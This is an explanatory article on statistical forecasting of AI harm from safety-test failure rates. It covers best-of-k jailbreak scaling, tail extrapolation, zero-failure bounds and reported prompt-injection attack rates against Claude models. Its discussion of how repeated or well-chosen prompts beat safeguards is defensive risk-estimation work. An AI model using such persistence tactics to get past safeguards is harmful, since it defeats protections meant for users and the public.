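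### When the overall figure is the right one

Sometimes the overall figure is what a forecaster needs. Suppose Model A answers customers at one company and Model B at another, and each test copied the mix of requests its company receives. Out of a million requests at each company, the forecaster should expect 39,000 failures at the first and 103,000 at the second, even though the second has the safer model. But the forecaster needs the category rates to work out that the second company's failures would rise to 155,000 if it switched to Model A.

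The overall rate is therefore the right one to use when the test has the same mix of requests as the situation being forecast. For a forecast of total harm, the failures must also be about equally serious. If one failure in the most dangerous category does as much damage as a thousand others, the average is almost useless for estimating harm, even when the mixes match.

If the mix of categories in the test differs from the mix in use, a forecaster can still put limits on the failure rate in use. Suppose the dangerous category makes up 10 per cent of the test in the running example but 40 per cent of requests in the new setting. If all the failures are in that category, its failure rate is 20 per cent, and the overall rate in the new setting is 0.4 × 20 = 8 per cent. If none are, the rest of the test has a failure rate of 2.2 per cent, and the overall rate in the new setting is 0.6 × 2.2 =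 1.3 per cent. So a published rate of 2 per cent could mean a rate of 1.3 to 8 per cent in the new setting. This assumes that each category has the same failure rate in use as in the test, which often isn't true.

The mix of requests made a large difference for Claude Fable 5. Its safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. When a classifier detects one in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers instead. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5 per cent of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI found the model refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Other testers got figures in between, with 8 per cent of tasks in a broad index from the firm Artificial Analysis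 and about 35 per cent in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks.

These figures can all be correct. The launch announcement also said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to the weaker model, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later described the launch version as blocking almost all biology queries. The worst-case formula also works in reverse. If the safeguards trigger in practically every session that touches on biology or cybersecurity, those sessions must make up less than about 5 per cent of the total.

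The effect on benchmark scores was just as uneven. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that refusals mattered mainly on four benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of letting the weaker model answer, the model's score on the overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. Its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, dropping it from 2nd place to 94th.

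"Less than 5 per cent" is the right figure for estimating how often a typical customer will notice the safeguards. For a biologist, the figure at launch was close to 100 per cent. A forecaster of biological misuse needs to know the share of dangerous requests that get past the safeguards. Neither figure provides this, because both measure how often the safeguards trigger, and most people who trigger them are asking harmless questions.

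Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August 2026 and reported about 85 per cent fewer biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model. If nearly all biology queries triggered a fallback before, roughly 15 per cent still did afterwards, averaged across all kinds of biology query. Everyday health questions benefited most, while Anthropic said requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to the weaker model. LatchBio tested the later Fable 5.1 on biological research and still got refusals on every long-horizon task and nearly all biosecurity and therapeutics tasks.

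### One product among seven

Averages over products raise the same problem. In the autumn of 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested how seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, answered voters' questions about the US midterm elections. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the project had analysed 151,872 answers by late October and found large differences between products and between questions in English and Spanish.

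*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported that 14 per cent of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. That average is well below the rate for Claude, which was one in three, and for Copilot, which was one in four, but above ChatGPT's rate of one in ten. A larger sample would not have changed that. If the seven products supplied equal shares of the answers, the other four must have averaged about 7 per cent. With equal shares, the same 14 per cent average could also have come from one product that was wrong 98 per cent of the time and six that were never wrong.

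Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API rather than the consumer product. The objection is reasonable, since Fable 5.1 did much worse on harmful requests through the API. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's web interface, which would mean the choice of interface explains little of the gap. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers, so its one-in-four rate may be out of date.

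A forecast of how many voters will get bad information should weight each product by the number of voters who ask it, whereas the 14 per cent figure weights each product by its number of answers in the test. The forecast should also treat Spanish speakers separately. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers in a study were incomplete or outdated. That is more than double the 14 per cent for October, but the September figure includes incomplete answers, so the two figures don't show that chatbots improved.

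### From groups to individuals

Forecasters also look for patterns in averages across countries, companies or products. They commit what social scientists call the ecological fallacy if they assume that a pattern among groups also holds among the individuals in them.

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration that a correlation across groups can reverse among individuals. In the 1930 US census, immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the United States, with a correlation of +0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. But states with a larger share of foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate.

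The same thing could easily happen with AI products. Suppose two apps use the same model, and in both the failure rate is twice as high for teenagers as for adults. In the first app, the rates are 3 per cent for adults and 6 per cent for teenagers, and teenagers make 10 per cent of requests, so the overall rate is 3.3 per cent. In the second, the rates are only 1 and 2 per cent because the owner, knowing how young its users are, has added stricter filters. Teenagers make 50 per cent of requests there, and the overall rate is 1.5 per cent. Someone who saw only the overall rates and the share of requests from teenagers could wrongly conclude that the model is safer with teenagers.

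Duncan and Davis devised their limits in response to Robinson's problem. Under these limits, the failure rate for teenagers could be anywhere from 0 to 33 per cent in the first app and from 0 to 3 per cent in the second. A forecaster who wants to know whether teenagers are at greater risk needs separate rates for teenagers and adults from at least one of the apps. Overall rates from a hundred more apps would narrow the answer only if nearly all the users of some of those apps were teenagers, or nearly all were adults.

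## What does an average rate say about repeated attempts and large numbers of users?

Prompts differ in how often they fail, just as categories do, and the differences start to matter once somebody can try the same thing repeatedly. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful response with probability $p$ on each try, independently of the other tries. The chance that $k$ tries are all harmless is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one harmful response is

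1 − (1 − p)^k

For a prompt with $p$ = 0.01, this gives 1 per cent for one try and 63 per cent for 100. But a forecaster who knows only that $p$ averages 1 per cent over all the prompts in a test can't put that average into the formula. These three invented models all have a one-shot rate of 1 per cent:

| Chance of failure on each try | Best of 1 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every prompt | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
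| 10% for one prompt in ten, 0% for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% for one prompt in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

### The limits on a best-of-k rate

A model with a one-shot rate of 1 per cent must have a best-of-100 rate between 1 and 63 per cent. To prove this, write $f(p) = 1-(1-p)^k$ and let $m$ be the average of $p$ over the prompts. The second derivative of $f$ is $-k(k-1)(1-p)^{k-2}$, which is never positive, so the curve is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening.

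Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average. The best-of-k rate is the average of $f(p)$, so it can't exceed $f(m)$, and it equals $f(m)$ when every prompt has the same $p$. For the lower limit, note that a concave curve never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. Since $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$, $f(p)$ is at least $p$ for every prompt, and the average of $f(p)$ is at least $m$. The two are equal when every prompt either always fails or never does. Together,

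m ≤ best-of-k rate ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

If the 2 per cent in the running example were a one-shot rate, the best-of-100 rate could be anywhere from 2 to 87 per cent. The upper limit depends on the tries being independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may exceed it, because later tries are more likely to work.

### The threat decides which model is worse

An attacker who needs help with one particular task and is willing to ask 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of success against the model in the top row of the table (the "uniform" model), but a 1 per cent chance against the model in the bottom row (the "patchy" model).

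An attacker who can choose the prompt would prefer the patchy model. Finding a prompt that works takes about 100 tries on either model, but on the patchy model that prompt works every time, and the attacker can share it. Each further success on the uniform model takes about another 100 tries. Developers look for such prompts by searching for the worst failures, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that these searches don't measure how likely the failures are among ordinary prompts.

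For a large number of users who each ask once, the two models are equally bad. If a million people each send one prompt drawn at random from the same population as the test prompts, the expected number of failures is 10,000 for both models. The chance of at least one failure among $n$ such requests is also the same, at $1-(1-m)^n$. The average is the right figure to use here because each request involves a new random prompt as well as a new response. So a mean one-shot rate is enough to forecast the number of failures in mass use, if the test prompts resemble real ones, but not to forecast what a persistent attacker can achieve.

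### Where real models fall

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often prompt injection succeeded, both per attempt and per scenario. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker 200 times on each of 40 coding scenarios. Without the extra detectors that Anthropic adds to its products, the attacker succeeded in 9.26 per cent of attempts on Fable 5.1, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts at that rate would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in each. The attacker never succeeded in the other nine, so the vulnerability was uneven.

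With reasoning switched on, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.68 per cent of attempts and 27 of 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 was therefore about three and a half times as vulnerable as Opus 5 when measured by attempts, but only 15 per cent more vulnerable when measured by scenarios. The test was designed to favour the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models.

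The gap can be far wider with more tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. They first generated a single response by choosing the most likely next token at every step, then sampled 10,000 more at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with a harmful response in 10,000 |
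|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looked only slightly safer than Llama 3.1 8B when each request was tried once, but after 10,000 tries per request, it had failed on about a third as many of them.

False alarms from the judge can inflate the figures in the right-hand column because they accumulate over so many tries. If the judge wrongly flagged one response in 10,000, a model that never failed would still score 63 per cent. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests that false alarms were much rarer than that on its responses, but they may have been more common on responses from other models.

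Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. The formula still works if an attacker rewords the request at random on each try, but $p$ is then the average failure probability across the wordings.

### Why the average rises slowly

For a single prompt, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ = 0.5, that chance halves with every attempt and is about 0.2 per cent after nine. But in several large experiments, the share of prompts for which every attempt had failed fell much more slowly. It roughly followed a power law, $ak^{-b}$, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share by the same factor.

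Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both can be true. They used published results from small models attempting 128 maths problems and from jailbreak tests of leading models on 159 harmful prompts. Each problem or prompt followed the exponential curve. The power law appeared only in the average, because a few had extremely small success probabilities and took far more attempts to succeed than the rest.

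Suppose the chance $p$ of breaking a prompt on a single try varies evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The average of $(1-p)^k$, which is the share of prompts still unbroken after $k$ tries, is then $1/(k+1)$, so 10 per cent are unbroken after nine tries and 1 per cent after 99. The prompts still unbroken after $k$ tries mostly have $p$ below about $1/k$. If the share of prompts with $p$ below a small value $x$ is proportional to $x^b$, the unbroken share is therefore proportional to $k^{-b}$. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this and also the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent $b$ in the average implies that the density of prompts near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$.

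For one model, Llama 3 8B, the unbroken share fell faster than any power law would. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every individual prompt had succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so there was no tail of very resistant prompts to slow the decline.

The mean one-shot rate contains almost no information about that tail. Suppose $p$ is 0.02 for half of a model's prompts and 0.00001 for the other half. Making the model immune to the second half would lower the mean only from 1.0005 to 1 per cent, but it would lower the best-of-k rate after a million tries per prompt from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

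### From a hundred tries to a thousand

Testers who record how often each prompt fails can estimate the tail and extrapolate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fitted it to the number of successes in 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests. Their preferred formula starts from the measured rate at $n$ tries and predicts the rate at a larger number, $N$:

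rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

The fitted exponent $α$ plays the same role as $b$ above. For example, if the best-of-100 rate is 60 per cent and $α$ is 0.4, the unbroken share falls from 40 per cent at 100 tries to 16 per cent at 1,000, so the predicted best-of-1,000 rate is 84 per cent.

Feng and colleagues tested the Beta method on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Its predictions for 1,000 tries missed the measured rate by 1.66 percentage points on average. A more obvious method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k and averages the results, missed by 12.04 points because it sets p = 0 for any request on which all 100 tries failed, and so predicts that no further try will succeed. In one case the more obvious method predicted 77 per cent, the Beta method predicted 89 and the measured rate was 93.

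The method needs fairly little data. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error was still only 2.9 points. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also fits a Beta distribution to raw counts of successes and tries, and improves the predictions further by dividing the tries unequally between problems.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, objects that the power law is only an approximation. In tests on 400 harmful prompts, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred, instead of staying constant. Biroli instead treats $p$ as roughly log-normal across prompts, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Very resistant prompts are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the share of prompts still unbroken falls faster and faster as tries accumulate.

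Biroli fitted both versions to results from up to 100 tries on two small Qwen models and extrapolated to 10,000 tries. The log-normal version typically misjudged the share of prompts still unbroken by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the Beta version of Feng and colleagues. Few prompts were left unbroken after 10,000 tries, so the difference hardly affects the success rate. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether any prompts can never be broken.

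Some researchers have also reported that the unbroken share eventually starts to fall exponentially. According to Biroli, this can happen simply because the test has a limited number of prompts. Once only the hardest prompt is left, the average follows that prompt's exponential curve. A test with more prompts would include harder ones, so the change would come later. The same effect might explain Llama 3 8B's departure from the power law, in which case a larger set of prompts would have restored the power-law tail.

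The log-normal version extrapolated well with each of Biroli's two judges, although one flagged 4.4 per cent of a model's responses and the other 0.3 per cent. Human review confirmed only 14 per cent of the first judge's flags, compared with 79 per cent of the second's, so an extrapolation can accurately predict the rate of flags and still be a poor estimate of harm.

### From a thousand prompts to a million

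Widespread use also brings new prompts, some of which may be far more dangerous than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast how dangerous the worst of these prompts will be.

Their method starts by measuring the elicitation probability of every test prompt, which is the $p$ of the formulas above. This can reveal risk even when no test response was harmful, because a prompt with a 1 per cent chance of eliciting a harmful response will usually get a harmless one if it is tried only once. The next step is to estimate the tail quantiles. The quantile $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, so it is roughly the value to expect from the worst of $n$ prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts gives direct estimates up to about $Q(1{,}000)$, and quantiles for larger $n$ must be forecast.

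To extend the series, Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores rise linearly with $\log n$. They fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 per cent. A tenfold increase in prompts has then reduced $-\log_{10} p$ from 3 to 2. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase also multiplies it by two-thirds:

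| One prompt in | $-\log_{10} p$ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% | test |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% | test |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 | 26% | forecast |

Even if hardly any prompt in a test had more than a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, the results can imply that a million prompts would include one that causes harm in about a quarter of attempts.

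Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ prompts in use. The forecast is simply $Q(n)$.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 13 per cent, the forecast in the example is one in 100,000.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful response when each of the $n$ prompts gets a single try. It can be high even if no prompt is dangerous by itself: 10,000 prompts that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm give an aggregate risk of 63 per cent.

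The main experiments covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The team forecast from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the results with much larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the test prompts, so that its forecast came from typical prompts and not from the worst ones. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten:

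| Risk measure | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The two methods also tended to err in opposite directions. Forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34 per cent of the time with the line and 72 per cent of the time with the baseline. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the line tended to overestimate the risk, while the baseline, which relied on typical prompts, tended to underestimate it.

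Still, an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of their forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny because, for efficiency, the team usually measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence instead of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

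Angell and colleagues criticise relying on such hand-made proxies. They estimate the chance of any harmful response by sampling from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweighting the results to match the original. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside forecasters rarely have for commercial models.

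Jones and colleagues assumed that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and they never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would mean extrapolating by six orders of magnitude. They expect the trend to continue, but nobody has checked it over that range.

The forecast can be wrong even when the line is extended only a short distance. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into three parts. The first is random noise in the highest scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second comes from the true tail curving away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third comes from a rare and dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test but present in use, which makes the forecast too low. In one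 of the paper's experiments, such prompts made up 0.32 per cent of the total. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one.

This can happen even when both sets come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one of the worse cases it was too low by a factor of about 60, though the larger set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test. The harm is mild, but the result casts doubt on the tendency to err on the side of caution that Jones and colleagues found. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model until its tail follows the line, which only a developer can do.

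### The most useful second number

The mean one-shot rate doesn't show how $p$ varies between prompts. What an attacker can do with a well-chosen prompt depends on the highest values of $p$, while the lowest values determine how many goals a persistent attacker will still fail to achieve. Publishing every prompt's failure rate would settle both questions for the tested prompts, but a developer can answer much of the second by reporting one more number, the success rate at a larger value of $k$.

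The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model from another Gray Swan test. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. From the one-attempt rate alone, Jensen's limits put the 100-attempt rate between 4.7 and 99 per cent. Adding the ten-attempt rate narrows that to between 61 and 98 per cent, whatever the distribution of $p$, as long as the attempts are independent.

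The bottom of that range corresponds to a test in which 7.7 per cent of attempts succeed against 61 per cent of the targets and none succeed against the others. The top corresponds to a test in which every attempt succeeds against just under 1 per cent of the targets and 3.9 per cent of attempts succeed against the rest. Both tests would produce the published rates for one and ten attempts. The measured 63 per cent is close to the bottom, which suggests that a large minority of the targets were very resistant.

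A forecaster who has the rates at 10 and 100 attempts can also estimate the exponent in Feng and colleagues' formula without seeing individual results. The share of targets left unbroken fell from 66.4 to 37 per cent as attempts rose tenfold, so $α$ is about 0.25 and the predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 79 per cent. The true rate would be higher if the exponent keeps rising, as Biroli's results suggest, but it would stay at 63 per cent if the remaining targets are completely immune.

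A simpler rule needs only one best-of-$k$ rate. If we treat each block of $k$ attempts as a single large attempt, Jensen's limits put the rate at a larger number of attempts $K$ between $R$ and $1-(1-R)^{K/k}$, where $R$ is the rate at $k$ attempts. On a newer version of Gray Swan's test, Anthropic reports rates for Fable 5.1 of 0.1 per cent at one attempt, 0.7 per cent at ten and 1.0 per cent at 15. The one-attempt rate would allow a best-of-100 rate of up to about 9.5 per cent, and the best-of-15 rate lowers that limit to about 6.5 per cent. Measuring the rate at 100 attempts would have made this extrapolation unnecessary, so the best rate to report alongside the one-attempt rate is the rate at the number of attempts a real attacker is likely to make.

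## How far should a low or zero failure rate lower the estimate of risk?

Some models pass a safety test without a single failure, but a model with a rare and serious fault would also pass most small tests. A clean result is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have failed at least once on the same prompts.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each prompt with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then passes all $n$ prompts with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

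(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless the test is very small. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to use it when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their keyhole operations.

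AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model which passes all of them has an upper bound on its failure rate of 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. One failure would raise the bound to 0.91 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence level usually attached to the zero-failure bound means that a model with a higher failure rate would pass every prompt less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the forecaster believed before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

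*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a two-sided interval, which at the 95 per cent level replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula and raises the bound for 520 prompts with no failures to 0.71 per cent. The same method, called the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson interval, also works when there are some failures. The upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer. The lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing as many, or more. For the running example of 20 failures in 1,000, the interval is 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. For Anthropic's result of four failures in 328 prompts for Claude 2, it is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent, so the upper limit is more than nine times the lower.

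The bound is much looser for a single category than for the whole test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists can apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients. If a model passed all 1,000 prompts in a test with ten categories of 100 prompts each, the upper bound would be 0.3 per cent overall but 3 per cent for each category.

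These bounds also assume that the judge notices every failure. If it catches only half of harmful responses, the bound for 520 prompts doubles to 1.15 per cent. Judges can differ by far more than that. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, had three models check the same 120 conversations between Claude Opus 4.7 and a simulated user for deception. Grok 4.3 found a violation in 1 per cent of them, Opus 4.7 itself in 3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 36 per cent. A forecaster who saw only Grok 4.3's figure would have concluded that violations were very rare.

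### Bounding one rate or comparing two

Bounding one model's failure rate takes far fewer prompts than showing that one model is safer than another. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299 prompts in a test, so 299 prompts without a failure are enough to bound the rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. By contrast, Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new model has halved the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

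The difference comes from chance variation. On 520 prompts, the two models would fail 5.2 and 2.6 times on average, and the better model could easily fail as often as the worse one. In Kaur's simulations, a test of AdvBench's size detected the improvement only 22.6 per cent of the time. The largest of the eight test sets in the study, with 2,100 prompts, detected it 59.3 per cent of the time. A small test can therefore justify a claim that a model's failure rate is below 1 per cent, even when it can't justify a claim that the model fails less often than its predecessor.

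### Why an upper bound is a poor estimate

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses a medical example to argue against taking the upper bound as the estimate, as a cautious forecaster might. A chemical that radiologists have long given to patients before scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000. The first 167 patients to receive a new version have no such reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent, twelve times the known rate for the old chemical, although the only evidence about the new one is favourable.

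They instead start from a prior distribution for the rate. They suppose that the new chemical's expected rate is 0.15 per cent, the same as the old one's, with a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 0.75 per cent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected rate falls to 0.022 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 0.11 per cent.

The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior, even when the forecaster tries to choose a neutral one. A Beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$ is equivalent to having already seen $a$ failures in $a+b$ trials, so after $n$ clean trials the expected rate is $a/(a+b+n)$. Statisticians often treat both $a=b=1$ and $a=b=0.5$ as neutral. After 520 clean prompts, the expected rate is 0.19 per cent with the first prior and 0.10 per cent with the second. In a million similar requests, a forecaster would expect about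 1,900 failures with the first and 960 with the second, compared with 5,700 at the upper bound.

A cautious input can make the final forecast less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023 per cent for the test's false positive rate. Using that bound in Bayes' rule gives her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder, whereas using the expected false positive rate, about 0.007 per cent, gives 5.3 per cent. A forecaster who assumes a cautiously high false positive rate for an AI judge would make the same mistake and dismiss too many flagged responses as false alarms.

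### How far a clean result moves the odds

If high-risk and low-risk models have failure rates of $p_{high}$ and $p_{low}$, they pass all $n$ prompts with probabilities $(1-p_{high})^n$ and $(1-p_{low})^n$. Dividing the first by the second gives

likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − p_high) ÷ (1 − p_low)]^n

When both rates are small, this is roughly $e^{-n(p_{high}-p_{low})}$, where $n(p_{high}-p_{low})$ is how many more failures a high-risk model would produce on average than a low-risk one in the same test. If the difference is only a fraction of one failure, a clean result is weak evidence.

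Kaur applies the formula to a test of 520 prompts with no failures, assuming that a high-risk model fails on 0.1 per cent of prompts and a low-risk one on 0.05 per cent. The high-risk model would fail 0.52 times on average and the low-risk one 0.26 times, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A forecaster who began with even odds should lower the probability of high risk only to 43.5 per cent. With rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls to 6.8 per cent. Zero failures in 520 prompts is therefore strong evidence about fairly common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

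Kaur sets the low rate at half the high one because that is the improvement developers most often claim. A larger gap between the two rates would make clean results stronger evidence, but only up to a point. Even if the low-risk model never failed, 520 clean prompts would give a likelihood ratio of 0.59 against a rate of 0.1 per cent, and the probability would fall only to 37 per cent.

Kaur also calculates how many clean prompts it takes to divide the odds of high risk by two, ten or a hundred, again with the low rate at half the high one:

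| High-risk failure rate | Odds divided by 2 | Odds divided by 10 | Odds divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Testing for a failure rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many prompts. If 100,000 independent prompts is the most anyone can run, a test with no failures can't halve the odds for failures rarer than about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging the test at that point and rely on other evidence. Nobody has good measurements of how often models give dangerous help with, say, biological weapons, so it isn't clear which categories of failure fall below this limit.

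Researchers with more access to a model can do better than plain sampling. For a given prompt, Nazeri and colleagues steer the model towards harmful responses, then add up the probabilities that the original model assigns to the ones they find. If the judge labels those responses correctly, the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of harm, since there may be other harmful responses they didn't find. A plain sample with no harmful responses never gives a lower bound above zero. Researchers with that access can also use Angell and colleagues' reweighting method.

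### When one failure outweighs a clean result

The probability of exactly one failure in $n$ prompts is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, so the likelihood ratio of that result is

(p_high ÷ p_low) × [(1 − p_high) ÷ (1 − p_low)]^(n − 1)

If a high-risk model fails on 0.1 per cent of prompts and a low-risk model on 0.05 per cent, exactly one failure in 520 prompts is 1.54 times as likely with the high-risk model. Starting from even odds, that result raises the probability of high risk by 11 points, to 61 per cent, whereas no failures in 520 prompts would lower it by only 6.5 points. The failure alone doubles the odds of high risk, and it would take 1,386 clean prompts to cancel that increase.

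For a test of this size, Kaur finds that a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the high-risk rate is below 0.133 per cent, and weaker evidence when it is above that. Once the rate exceeds about 0.27 per cent, one failure in 520 points towards low risk, because a high-risk model would usually have failed more often. At a rate of 1 per cent, a forecaster who started at even odds would put the probability of high risk at 13 per cent after one failure and 7 per cent after none.

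A failure that testers can reproduce is also strong evidence that the model is capable of producing the harmful output. A clean result is almost no evidence that it isn't, since a model that rarely produces the output would usually pass too. For a forecast about determined attackers, one reproducible failure can therefore matter more than a very low overall failure rate.

### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

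The formula for a clean result also applies to red teaming, in which experts look for weaknesses and adapt their attacks to the model's responses. The two failure rates become the chance that the exercise succeeds against a high-risk model and the chance that it succeeds against a low-risk one. Kaur gives invented examples to show why both matter:

| Success against high-risk models | Success against low-risk models | Likelihood ratio after one exercise finds nothing | After five find nothing |
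|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

One unsuccessful exercise of the kind in the top row is about as strong evidence as 4,400 clean prompts when the forecaster is comparing failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. The exercise in the bottom row provides no evidence, despite having the same 90 per cent success rate against high-risk models, because it succeeds just as often against safe models. The strength of the evidence depends on discrimination, the difference between the procedure's success rates against high-risk and safe models. A reported attack success rate gives the forecaster at most one of those two rates.

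Forecasters can easily overcount exercises. An expert who sends a hundred messages, basing each on the last response, has carried out one exercise, not a hundred independent trials. A second trial would require a different expert to start again without knowing what the first had learned.

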